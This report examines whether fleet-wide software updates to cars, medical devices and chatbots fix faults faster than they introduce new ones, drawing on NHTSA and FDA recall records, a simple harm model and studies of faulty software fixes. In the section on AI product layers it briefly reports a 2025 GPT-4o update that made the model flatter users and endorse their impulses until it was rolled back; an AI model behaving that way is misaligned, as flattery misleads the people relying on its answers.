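# Does fleet-wide updating of deployed AI fix problems faster than it creates new ones?

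## What a fleet-wide update is, and what recall records contain

A fleet-wide update is one software change that a company applies to every copy of a product already in use, such as a family car, a hospital infusion pump, a driverless taxi or a chatbot. Many of these are over-the-air (OTA) updates, which arrive wirelessly, so nobody has to visit a dealer or a clinic. Chatbot users connect to a model on the company's servers, so the company makes the change there.

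A single update to identical copies of a product can fix a fault in all of them at once or introduce a new one, and both happen. The harder question is the balance between the two, which depends on how often an update works as intended, how often it leaves the old fault in place or adds a new one, and how long products run with a fault in the meantime. The longest relevant public record comes from recalls. A recall is a formal, reported correction or removal of a product with a safety defect or legal violation, and the correction may be only a software update. US regulators have collected recall reports on vehicles and medical devices for decades.

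### Who makes each claim

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has made the most direct case for fixing all cars at once. Waymo (2023) described regular software releases that improve driving across all its cars, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeated the idea as "accelerated, continuous learning and improvement".

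Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, makes a similar claim about privately owned cars. When Tesla recalled 1.1 million cars over their power windows, Musk called the fix "a tiny over-the-air software update", according to Fortune (2022). Some months later he wrote that the word "recall" was "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for such a repair, Fortune (2023) reported. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, distinguishes "physical" recalls from "virtual" ones and expects virtual recalls to reach nearly 100 percent of affected vehicles. But Smith still considers them recalls, because an easy repair does not make the underlying danger any smaller.

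OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends gradual release on related grounds. It argues that if AI advances step by step, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one in use, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This is mainly an argument for making later systems safer. Learning from deployment protects people using the present system only if corrections can reach them quickly. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected in March 2025 that the statement tilted the company towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

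People who build and study vehicle software argue the opposite. David Kelly of Cubic, a company that supplies wireless connections for cars, told Just Auto that a failed update is a passing nuisance on a phone but may be a matter of life and death in a car. Kelly therefore wants carmakers to have a reliable means of rollback, which is the return of a system to an earlier version after a faulty update. Guidehouse Insights gives a small example of a regression, a fault that an update introduces into something that worked before. A new version of Summon, the Tesla feature that moves a parked car without a driver inside, mostly refused to move a car with walls close on either side, although the earlier version could. The owner had no way to return to the older software. Makers sometimes block rollback on purpose, since an old version may contain security holes that the new one closed.

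Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and the primary author of the UL 4600 safety standard for autonomous vehicles, told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that constant OTA changes would overwhelm regulators' ability to manage safety through recalls. Three years later, his *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* counted three problems that Waymo had quickly fixed while it kept driving, only to have further incidents and a recall: flooded roads, stopped school buses and freeway construction zones. His complaint is more about failed remedies, which leave the original fault wholly or partly in place, than about updates that break working software. Some of the quick fixes were limits on where the cars could drive rather than new code. Smith describes the pressure behind such cases: a company that can quickly repair its cars by OTA update has seconds to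 make decisions that once took weeks, such as whether to switch off a defective feature and how much to test the fix before sending it.

Two minor collisions in Phoenix on December 11, 2023 fit both claims. A Waymo car struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo car struck the same pickup. Neither car had riders and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software had wrongly predicted how the towed vehicle would move. The company began sending a correction on December 20 and had updated the entire fleet by January 12, so the last car kept the fault for up to 32 days after the collisions. The exposure time, the total time that products in use spend with a given fault, was longer because the cars had the fault before anyone knew of it.

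### How a US vehicle recall runs

In February 2024, Waymo filed a recall for software that no longer ran on any of its cars. The recall procedure dates from a time when dealers repaired cars with spare parts. The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* requires a manufacturer to act once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety, or once it decides that a vehicle does not meet a federal safety standard. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can also investigate and order a recall after giving the manufacturer a chance to argue against it.

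The manufacturer first sends NHTSA a defect report, known as a Part 573 report after the regulation that requires it. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) lists its contents as the product, the safety problem, and the plan for a free repair, legally called a "remedy." The manufacturer must notify owners by first-class mail within 60 days of filing the report. If no remedy exists yet, owners get an interim letter and later a second one. Manufacturers must also send letters for OTA repairs, so an owner may get a letter about a defect that has already been fixed.

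The manufacturer may repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price less depreciation. If it does not repair the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, the U.S. Code requires it to replace the vehicle or refund the owner. Owners have no right to a free remedy if the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the recall notice.

Progress reports follow for eight consecutive quarters, then once a year for three years. Congress wrote that schedule into law in 2021, although the text of the older regulation, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, still has six quarters. From these reports NHTSA calculates the completion rate, the share of recalled products still in use that have received the remedy:

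completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach) × 100

Vehicles that a dealer inspected and found in no need of repair count as remedied. Large recalls count more than small ones in the agency's averages. One manufacturer completed 100 percent of a recall of about 700 vehicles and 86 percent of another of about 3,000, so its average is 89 percent rather than the unweighted 93 percent. The major makers' completion rate was about 62 percent across the recalls of 2018 to 2022.

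NHTSA acknowledges that it cannot verify how many vehicles a manufacturer has repaired or how many have left the road. It also does not grade recalls by severity, so an incorrect tire-pressure label and a failing brake each count as one recall. It does monitor some recalls more closely because it treats them as high-risk, including repeat recalls and those with OTA remedies. A manufacturer issues a repeat recall when an earlier recall's remedy failed, was incomplete or caused a regression.

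### How the FDA sorts medical device recalls

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls of medical devices. It defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a product that violates the laws the agency administers, where the agency would otherwise take legal action. Firms start nearly all of these recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one.

Unlike NHTSA, the FDA grades each recall by danger:

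- Class I: a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

Devices also fall into Classes I to III, but in the opposite order, with Class III the riskiest. A Class I recall can therefore concern a Class II device.

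Each recall also receives a root-cause code. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, found 42 codes in use, six of them for software: software design, software design change, software change control, software design in the manufacturing process, software manufacturing or deployment, and software in the use environment. The two codes with "change" in their names matter most for updates because they distinguish faults introduced by a modification from faults in the original design. They do not show whether the modification went to devices already in hospitals or only to new ones.

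The codes should be read with some caution. The analysis comes mainly from the manufacturer's own quality staff, and Chen and colleagues say the FDA checks that the reasoning is sound. About a quarter of the 43,100 recalls in their main group are coded "other" or "under investigation by firm", neither of which identifies the cause.

### What recall records leave out

Some repairs never become recalls. US law requires a recall for a safety defect but not for an improvement to a car that is already reasonably safe, and manufacturers and regulators often disagree about which is which. A manufacturer that considers a problem harmless may send the same kind of OTA update as a "customer service campaign". NHTSA may still have a record of it, because a separate regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires manufacturers to give the agency copies of notices they send to owners or dealers about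 any defect, "whether or not such defect is safety-related". A company that owns its whole fleet has no outside owners or dealers to notify, so its updates may not leave this record.

Because of that gap, Koopman asks Waymo what other quick fixes it has made after incidents that led to no headlines and no recall. In all three of Koopman's cases, the recall came only after prominent news coverage, though Koopman grants that the coverage may not have caused it. Waymo addressed the construction zones in a statement that Phil and Junko reprinted in *Weekly News*, saying it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and had "proactively notified state and federal regulators". The public has no list it could use to check how common such voluntary restrictions and notifications are.

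Other faults go unnoticed. The blog post *Potentially deadly automotive software* lists dangerous defects, mostly from NHTSA recall notices, including unintended acceleration, steering failures and headlights that go out on the road. The post describes the list as very partial and attributes the small number of deaths from many of these defects to luck. A fault that appears only in rare conditions may remain in a fleet for years before those conditions arise.

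The most serious gap in recall records for this question is that nobody has to report updates that caused no trouble. Calculating a failure rate per update requires the number of faulty updates and the total number of updates, and recall records include only some of the faulty ones. If ten recalls in one year trace back to faulty updates, the records can't show whether manufacturers sent out 100 updates that year, a failure rate of one in ten, or 10,000, a rate of one in a thousand.

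Recall records do support a narrower calculation: the share of software remedies that led to a repeat recall. Researchers can calculate this because every software remedy offered in a recall is on file. The result applies to repairs of known safety defects, which manufacturers often make in a hurry, so it may be a poor guide to routine updates.

### The three layers of an AI product

Chatbot companies file no Part 573 reports, and the word "update" covers three different kinds of change that they make. The first is to the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The second is to the instructions and ordinary software around the model: the system prompt (standing text that the model receives before each conversation), filters, memory and connections to other tools. The third is to the servers that run the model and the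 code that distributes requests among them.

OpenAI changed two of these layers within a few days in April 2025, after a new version of its model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and endorse their impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the retrained model went out to users on April 24 and 25. Late on Sunday, April 27, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the behavior without changing the weights. On Monday they began to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

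New weights are the hardest change to check because they can alter the answer to any question. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. An edit to the system prompt is faster to make and undo, but it also affects every conversation. A server fault can make answers worse even when the weights and prompt haven't changed.

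Driverless taxis have a comparable supporting layer in the remote help they rely on. When a power cut darkened traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. According to Waymo, quoted in Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The cars got stuck at the same time because they depended on the same remote help, not because an update had gone wrong.

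Companies often take the precaution of a staged release, sending an update to a small part of the fleet first and expanding it only if no fault appears. OpenAI did something similar in April, when it tried the new model with a small number of users, who liked it. It did not announce the change in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes had too little detail. The company counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT. Companies rarely publish a count of updates of any kind. Five updates are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the count excludes changes to prompts or servers.

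## When an update prevents more harm than it causes

Whether frequent updating makes a product safer depends on how much harm the updates prevent and cause, as well as how often they fail. An update that goes wrong one time in five may still be worth sending if it removes a dangerous fault. Even a far more reliable update may not be worth sending if the old fault hardly mattered.

### A simple model

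The expected harm from a fault is:

expected harm = harm rate × number of products × average exposure time

The harm rate is the average number of injuries or other losses per product per day. Each product's exposure time is the total time taken to notice the fault, build a repair and deliver it to the fleet. In Waymo's tow-truck case, building and delivering the repair took up to 32 days.

An update pays when the harm it removes exceeds the chance of a regression times the harm that the regression would cause:

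h × N × (T₀ − T₁) > p × r × N × T₂

Here h is the harm rate of the old fault and N is the number of products. T₀ is how long the old fault would last without the update, and T₁ is how long it lasts with it. On the other side, p is the chance of a regression, r is its harm rate and T₂ is how long it lasts. N cancels from both sides, so the size of the fleet affects how much harm is at stake but not whether the update prevents more harm than it causes.

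An example with invented numbers shows how the condition works. A company has 100,000 vehicles with a known fault that causes one injury per million vehicle-days, or one every ten days across the fleet. If the company does nothing, the fault will cause 100 injuries over the next 1,000 days. If the company builds and delivers an OTA repair in an average of five days, the fault will cause only 0.5 injuries before it is fixed. The repair has a 13 percent chance of introducing a regression that is ten times as harmful as the old fault and takes 30 days to remove. That regression would cause 30 injuries, so the risk of it adds 3.9 expected injuries, for a total of 4.4.

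| Invented case | Injuries without the update | From the old fault before the repair arrives | Expected from a regression | Total with the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 100 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Old fault 50 times rarer | 2 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Regression lasts 1,000 days | 100 | 0.5 | 130 | 130.5 |

In the first case, the update would be worth making even if a regression were certain, because the regression would cause 30 injuries and the repair prevents 99.5. If the old fault would have caused only two injuries, the same update does more harm than good on average, and it would be worth making only if the chance of a regression were below about 7 percent. Even in the first case, with a 13 percent chance of a regression, the update would do more harm than good on average if the regression went uncorrected for more than about 765 days.

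The model can also be used to estimate how much testing is worthwhile. In the first case, each day of delay leads to 0.1 injuries, and each percentage point off the chance of a regression prevents 0.3. Three more days of testing are therefore worthwhile if they lower that chance by more than one point. For the rarer fault, up to 150 days of testing would be worthwhile for the same improvement. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* describes a more elaborate model that weighs losses from attacks against the cost of developing and checking a patch, a small repair to existing software. It too shows that the earliest release is not always best.

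### The time it takes to notice a bad update

In the example, the regression lasts 30 days. Nobody recognizes the problem for the first 25, and the company then needs five to build and deliver a repair. Wireless updating shortens only the delivery. Building and delivering every repair instantly would prevent about 1.2 more expected injuries, while halving the time to notice the regression would prevent about 1.6.

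A large fleet makes rare faults easier to notice, although someone still has to connect the injuries with the software. A fault that causes one injury per million vehicle-days will injure someone every ten days on average in a fleet of 100,000 vehicles, but only every 1,000 days in a fleet of 1,000. For the same reason, a small trial can miss a rare fault.

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) checked 112 security patches from 1999 to 2001 and found that vendors had later revised or withdrawn 20. The median time from a faulty patch's release to the announcement of a problem was 17.5 days, the mean was 64 and the longest was 500. In 16 of the 20 cases, the vendor published a new patch with the announcement. This suggests that building the replacement rarely caused most of the delay, although some vendors may have known of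 the problem earlier and waited to announce it until they had a repair.

Beattie and colleagues wanted to help system administrators decide when to install a security patch. Their rule, which resembles the condition above, is to install it once the expected cost of a bad patch plus the cost of installation is no greater than the expected cost of a break-in. The chance that a patch will prove bad falls as other people use it without trouble, while the chance of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the security hole. From their data, they suggested installing patches 10 or 30 days after release. They joked in a footnote that this advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. A company that updates its whole fleet at once has the same problem, because it has no earlier users to learn from.

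A fix that doesn't work can take longer to correct than one that breaks something else. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, found a median of 33 days between a security fix that broke something and the next fix. When the first fix left part of the vulnerability open, the median was 181.5 days. A likely reason is that people complain when a working feature breaks, but few keep checking a vulnerability they believe is fixed. In the invented fleet, a 7 percent chance that the repair does nothing and goes uncorrected for 181.5 days would add about 1.3 injuries.

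### How often ordinary software fixes go wrong

The 13 percent in the example is an assumption. For cars, it can be checked directly against repeat recalls. Researchers have studied ordinary software for longer, and the rates they report vary widely depending on what they counted.

In a well-known estimate from *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, Frederick Brooks put the chance that a fix introduces another defect at 20 to 50 percent (as quoted by Software Quotes). Later measurements mostly fall below that range. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, examined developers' post-release fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The rate was 39 percent for fixes to concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous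 tasks.

Li and Paxson found lower figures for security fixes. They collected fixes for 3,094 publicly listed vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects and searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same vulnerability or the earlier fix. About 14 percent of the vulnerabilities had such changes spread over more than a day. They read 50 of these cases and judged that the first fix was incomplete in 26 and caused a regression in 17, with four cases counted as both. They estimated that about 7 percent of all security fixes are incomplete and about 5 percent cause a regression. Roughly 11 percent have at least one of these problems. The true rates are probably higher, since the search missed any later repair whose author did not mention the earlier one.

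The lowest figures come from researchers who could count a fix as faulty only when a later repair was explicitly linked to it. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied 6,946 fixed bugs that Google's automatic tester had found in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. At least 2.1 percent of the fixes later needed repair. In one case, a developer added code to keep an object in memory while the system closed a network connection, but some connections never had such an object. A second fix made the code check for the object first.

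*Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a much higher figure. Of the 100 fixes for neural-network code it examined, 29 percent introduced a new bug. The fixes were answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow, so they are weak evidence about updates that a company has tested and shipped.

Developers often go wrong by treating a symptom. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces 26 incomplete Linux fixes and reports cases in which a crash misled the developer about its cause. One developer wrongly removed an internal check, which allowed the kernel to release the same memory twice and so created a new security hole. A fix can also be too strict. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a new check on device names that rejected most of the valid ones. Unfamiliarity with the code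 also contributes. Yin and colleagues found that 27 percent of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files before.

The size of a fix matters too, because larger fixes tend to need more repair later. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) counted later repairs to more than 100,000 Linux kernel fixes. Fixes of one or two lines needed 2.3 follow-up fixes per hundred within two years, while fixes of 321 to 1,000 lines needed 63 per hundred. Fixes needed less repair overall than ordinary new code, but only because most fixes are small. At equal size, they needed slightly more. Retraining a language model is a much larger change than a typical kernel fix.

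These rates may not carry over to a fleet of identical products. Linux runs on a very wide range of hardware, and a fix that works on the developer's machine can fail on another. A carmaker has fewer combinations to test, though its software also has to handle roads and weather. A bad fix in these studies also doesn't have to be dangerous. The studies give a rough value for p in the harm model but none for r, the harm rate of the regression.

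### Repairs that need repairs

The model so far has assumed that the company removes a regression cleanly. In practice the repair is another update, which can also go wrong. Three of the 19 replacement patches in Beattie and colleagues' sample were also faulty, and one of those needed a third revision.

Suppose each repair introduces q new faults on average, and each new fault needs one repair. The original fault then leads to one repair, q further repairs, q² after those, and so on:

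total repairs = 1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1 / (1 − q), if q is below 1

If each repair creates an average of 0.1 new faults (q = 0.1), fixing one original fault takes about 1.1 repairs in total. When q is 0.5, the top of Brooks's range, it takes 2 repairs, and when q is 0.9 it takes 10. When q is 1 or more, each round of repairs creates at least as many faults as it removes, so the expected total has no limit.

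A q below 1 keeps the number of repairs finite, but harm also depends on how bad each new fault is. In the invented fleet, if every repair carries the same 13 percent chance of the same 30-injury regression, counting the regressions from later repairs raises the expected harm only from 3.9 injuries to about 4.5. If each new fault were instead ten times as harmful as the one before and lasted just as long, the expected harm from each successive repair would be 1.3 times the last. The total would then grow without limit, even though the company would make only 1.15 repairs on average. Real faults are unlikely to keep escalating like that, but a low rate of bad fixes is reassuring only if the bad fixes are not much worse than the faults they replace.

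Beale measured something close to q for the Linux kernel. Fixes made from 2018 to 2023 were followed by an average of 0.052 further fixes each within 180 days and 0.076 within two years. At pre-2026 rates, the figure reaches about 0.09 at five years. The count does not separate incomplete fixes from regressions. The two-year figure implies about 1.08 repairs per bug, far from the point at which repairs would multiply. That figure hardly changed over the six years, so the kernel's developers were not getting better at fixing bugs the first time.

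Chains of bad repairs do occur, and they can take a long time to resolve. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,542 changes that fixed regressions in the kernel and found that 60 of them, about 4 percent, had caused another regression. These formed 100 overlapping chains, 95 with two bugs and five with three. Within one Linux version, bugs on chains took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions. One chain began when a developer fixed a crash in the graphics code for some Intel chips, but the new code didn't detect the memory size correctly on an older chip. The repair for that caused a third bug, and the whole sequence took 290 days. Daniel Vetter, the graphics driver's main developer, wrote that he wanted to avoid regression fixes that themselves needed regression fixes.

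These rates depend on how hard people look for bugs. In 2026, as AI tools for finding bugs became widely used, developers began fixing kernel code more than six months old at about three times the usual rate, according to Beale. They also repaired earlier fixes at a similarly increased rate. The old code had not become worse, so many fixes that had seemed sound had contained faults all along. If the higher rate lasts, follow-ups per fix over five years would nearly double, to about 0.17. Beale calculates that the rate would have to stay at 20 to 25 times its old level before repairs multiplied without end.

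Developers would run short of time well before then. In Beale's model, total repair work at the late-2026 rate is about two and a half times its historical level. Among fixes to older code, the share with a recorded test has already fallen from 12 percent in mid-2025 to 7 percent a year later. Fixes written in mid-2026 have so far had fewer quick follow-ups than earlier ones did. They may be better fixes, or developers may be too busy with old bugs to have found the new ones yet.

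## How long vehicle repairs take to reach the fleet

A vehicle keeps its fault until someone installs the repair. In the harm model, this wait is the last part of T₁, the time the old fault lasts with the update. Carmakers have less control over the wait than most software companies do, because other people own the vehicles.

### Completion rates from 2010 to 2022

In a January 2025 study, NHTSA analyzed 3,297 recalls of cars, vans and light trucks from 2010 to 2022. By the fifth quarterly report after a remedy became available, the major manufacturers had repaired 61 percent of the recalled vehicles. The annual rate ranged from a low of 52 percent in 2015 to a high of 69 percent in 2022.

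Most recalls require a trip to the dealer, but federal law does not make private owners go. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by Congress's audit agency, notes that businesses, by contrast, may not sell a new car or rent out any car while it has an open recall.

Completion depends heavily on how soon a repair is ready. Manufacturers repaired roughly 80 percent of vehicles when owners learned of an available remedy within 60 days of the defect report, but roughly 50 percent when the remedy took a year. NHTSA starts counting quarters once the remedy exists, so the gap isn't simply due to late remedies having less time. The agency suspects that owners who ask for a repair and can't get one lose interest, but it has no data to prove this. Some of the gap probably has other causes, since late remedies were often for older cars. Still, when the agency tested 13 possible factors, delay was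 one of the three best predictors of completion, along with the manufacturer and the age of the oldest vehicle. A model using those three came within 10 percentage points of the true rate for only 61 percent of recalls.

Newer cars are more likely to be repaired because their owners already visit dealers for servicing and warranty work, and the dealers know how to contact them. As a car gets older, it loses value, changes hands and goes back to the dealer less often. In recalls from 2018 to 2022 where no vehicle was more than three years old, manufacturers repaired 84 percent of the vehicles.

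The recalls of Takata airbags involved old cars and a shortage of parts. Takata's defective inflators had caused more than 400 injuries and 27 deaths in the United States by the time of the GAO study. Even so, Mercedes-Benz had repaired only 12 percent of its Takata vehicles by the fifth quarter, compared with 70 percent in its other recalls. NHTSA then required manufacturers to do more to get cars repaired. They contacted owners at least once a month by certified mail, phone, email and social media, and offered loaner cars, towing and mobile repair. After years of these efforts, the manufacturers had repaired almost 80 percent of the recalled vehicles.

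### Wireless and dealer repairs, quarter by quarter

An OTA update removes the trip to the dealer, and the quarterly counts that manufacturers file with NHTSA show how much difference that makes. In the table below, the first row comes from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), on Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, and the others come from NHTSA reports 24V-051, 24V554, 25V585, 25V235, 25V282, 25V442, 25V160 and 24V615. Each percentage is a completion rate that still counts vehicles whose owners the manufacturer could not reach.

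| Recall | Repair | Vehicles recalled | 1st report | 2nd report | 3rd report | 4th report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Autopilot controls (23V838) | OTA | 2,031,220 | 89.7% | 94.4% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Tesla, warning-light font (24V-051) | OTA | 2,193,869 | 87.1% | 96.5% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
| Tesla, hood-latch warning (24V554) | OTA | 1,849,638 | 89.9% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Rivian, driver assistance (25V585) | OTA | 24,214 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | |
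| Hyundai, braking and acceleration (25V235) | OTA or dealer | 1,589 | 58.9% | 89.4% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| Volvo, rear camera (25V282) | OTA or dealer | 413,151 | 32.8% | 88.7% | 92.6% | |
| Ford, rear camera (25V442) | Software, dealer only | 200,237 | 19.8% | 31.5% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
| Ford, rear camera (25V160) | Software, dealer only | 2,290 | 14.5% | 14.9% | | |
| Tesla, roof trim (24V615) | Physical | 9,136 | 25.7% | 37.4% | 45.0% | 50.3% |

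These nine recalls are not a random sample, and all four purely wireless software recalls come from two electric-car makers, but the gap is very wide. Averaged over the first four reports, 61 percent of the Fords in the larger camera recall were still unrepaired, compared with 5 percent of the Teslas in the Autopilot recall. By that rough measure, the average Ford spent about 12 times as long with its fault as the average Tesla after the repair campaign began.

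Both Ford faults were in software, but repairing them required a dealer, according to RepairPal and *Ford Issues Its 11th Backup Camera Recall in 2025*, on the site CarComplaints. A software fix therefore doesn't necessarily reach the fleet quickly.

Comparing two Tesla recalls helps separate the effect of the delivery method from that of the manufacturer. In the roof trim recall, some cars lacked a primer that helps hold the trim in place, which a download can't fix. After five reports, Tesla had repaired 55.7 percent of the recalled cars, compared with 98.4 percent in its Autopilot recall at the same stage. The two repairs differ in urgency, so the delivery method may not account for the whole gap.

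Wireless delivery also seems to close most of the gap in repair rates between older and newer cars. The recall listing *Tesla, Inc* shows that the Autopilot recall included Model S cars from as far back as 2012. If owners of the older cars had responded as they usually do to dealer recalls, the overall repair rate could hardly have reached 98 percent.

The figures in the first column are not directly comparable, because the first report can cover anything from a few days to a full quarter. Volvo mailed its letters on June 27, 2025, three days before the quarter ended, which helps explain its 32.8 percent. Tesla began mailing letters about the hood latch only eight days before a quarter ended, but had already reached 89.9 percent in that quarter's report, because an OTA update can go out before the letters do. Rivian put its corrected software into new vehicles in May 2025 but did not file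 the recall until September, so many older vehicles had probably installed the software before the formal count began.

The quarterly counts behind Hyundai's rise from 59 to 95 percent combine wireless updates with dealer repairs, so they don't show how much of the rise came from wireless updates. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-235* (2025), Hyundai planned to ask every owner to visit a dealer and to offer the wireless update only to those who had opted in through Bluelink, its connected-car service. The fleet was also small and nearly new, and new cars are repaired at fairly high rates in dealer recalls too.

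### Do OTA recalls reach 95 percent?

*Automotive Software Recalls*, Warren's article on the consultancy Envorso's site AutoSoftToday, gives a figure of "95% or higher" for OTA recalls. It does not list the recalls, give a cut-off date or state a method of averaging.

The four purely wireless recalls in the table support the figure, since all of them passed 95 percent by the third report. The figure is less reliable for recalls that offer an OTA update as one of two options. Hyundai needed four reports to pass 95 percent, and Volvo had not done so by its third. Volvo's result depends partly on whether the rate counts the 25,416 vehicles whose owners' letters came back undelivered. Excluding all of them would raise the rate from 92.6 to 98.6 percent, but some may have received the update over the air anyway, so the higher rate is an upper limit.

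One of Ford's 2025 camera recalls, covering 1,076,138 vehicles, is a clearer exception. The listing *Rearview camera image may not display* puts it at 76 percent complete. *Ford Backup Camera Recall Affects 17 Models* describes the remedy as a dealer visit or an OTA update, but AutoSoftToday's *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display* marks the same recall as not OTA. An average that relied on such labels would leave out this recall, which offered wireless repair but fell well short of 95 percent completion.

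One Tesla recall, for a faulty seat-belt warning, also has a lower completion rate than the rest. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V376* (2026) gives 89.4 percent after seven quarterly reports, but does not record how Tesla delivered the repair. A rate of 95 percent seems realistic when the manufacturer can send the update directly to nearly every car, but too optimistic when only some cars or owners can receive it.

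### Why some cars never install an update

A manufacturer can send an update before the driver is ready to install it. Hyundai's *Infotainment Messaging for Over-The-Air Update* describes a screen that offers "Start Update" and "Later" after the download finishes and the driver switches off the car. To start the installation, the car must be off and in Park, with the parking brake on, the exterior lights off and the hood closed. The installation takes nine minutes, during which nobody can drive the car. These conditions are sensible for software that controls the brakes, but the fault remains for as long as the owner chooses "Later".

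Other owners never see the message. Some have not opted in to over-the-air updates, and a car in long-term storage or without a wireless signal may never download one.

The last few percent of cars are repaired very slowly. Eight quarters into the Autopilot recall, 23,728 cars still lacked the remedy. Tesla had repaired only 1,858 in the latest quarter, and at that pace the rest would take more than three years. Some of those cars may no longer be on the road. Tesla told NHTSA that no vehicles were scrapped, stolen or exported in any quarter, which can't be right for two million cars over two years. The completion rate among cars in use is therefore probably a little above 98.8 percent.

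Some software can't be updated over the air. AutoSoftToday's *May 2026 Automotive Software Recall Summary* explains that airbag and driver-assistance systems often need calibration, reprogramming under controlled conditions or a physical check afterwards. Owners therefore still have to make an appointment to update some of the most safety-critical software. Driverless fleet operators don't have to wait for owners to bring cars in, and Waymo took 23 days to send its tow-truck correction to every car.

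### How many recalls offer an OTA remedy

Tesla carried out the first widely recognized over-the-air (OTA) recall in 2014, for voltage fluctuations that could cause fires, according to AutoSoftToday's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026). The site counts a recall as OTA if the description of its remedy contains that term or a variant. In some of these recalls, many owners will still go to a dealer, so the site's figures measure how many vehicles might be repaired wirelessly, not how many were.

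AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* counted 39 software recalls in the first quarter of 2026, of which 15, or 38 percent, were eligible for an over-the-air update. Those 15 recalls covered 5.8 million of the 7.1 million vehicles affected, or 82 percent. The share by vehicles is higher mostly because of one Ford recall of more than 4.3 million vehicles. Without it, that share falls to a little over half.

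The share is smaller across all recalls, including those for mechanical faults. BizzyCar, which tracks recalls for dealers, put the usual figure in recent years at about 15 percent of recalled vehicles. BizzyCar's *Q1 2026 Automotive Recall Report* shows that it jumped to nearly half in the first quarter, again because of the Ford recall. In the second quarter, the latest with a published figure, it dropped to 3.1 percent of nearly 11 million vehicles, according to BizzyCar's *Quarterly Recall Report*. The combined figure for the two quarters is about 26 percent. One recall can move the figure so much that it is hard to judge the trend from either quarter.

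An earlier second-quarter count, which CDG News obtained from BizzyCar before the quarter closed, put the share at 5 percent. Updates sent straight from the manufacturer to the vehicle made up 3 points of that, and the other 2 points included software updates that involved a dealer. Large software recalls also still require dealer visits. In April 2026 Ford recalled 1,392,935 vehicles for a software fault that could cause an unexpected downshift and loss of control, and AutoSoftToday's *April 2026 Automotive Recall Summary* lists no over-the-air remedy for it.

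Over-the-air updates may also change why owners leave recalls unrepaired. GAO found that NHTSA had no plans to update its research on owners' reasons and recommended that it do so regularly, partly because of over-the-air updates. NHTSA agreed.

### The time before a repair is ready

Completion curves begin when a manufacturer has something to install. The fault is older than that, often by a long way.

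Tesla's Autopilot recall took far longer to file than to deliver. Digital Dealer reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 incidents in August 2021 and eventually reviewed nearly 1,000 crashes. The concern was that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed a recall. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the filing date as December 12, 2023, about 28 months after the investigation began. Tesla had updated about 90 percent of the cars by the end of March 2024, less than four months after filing. Updating every car on the day of filing would have shortened the total delay only slightly.

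The warning-light recall moved much faster. On January 8, 2024, NHTSA found during a routine audit that the letters on some of Tesla's brake warning lights were too small. Tesla decided on a recall two weeks later and began sending the update before the end of the month, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Letter height is easy to measure, but Tesla and NHTSA could argue for years about whether Autopilot's design encouraged misuse. The faults that most need fast correction may often be open to this kind of dispute.

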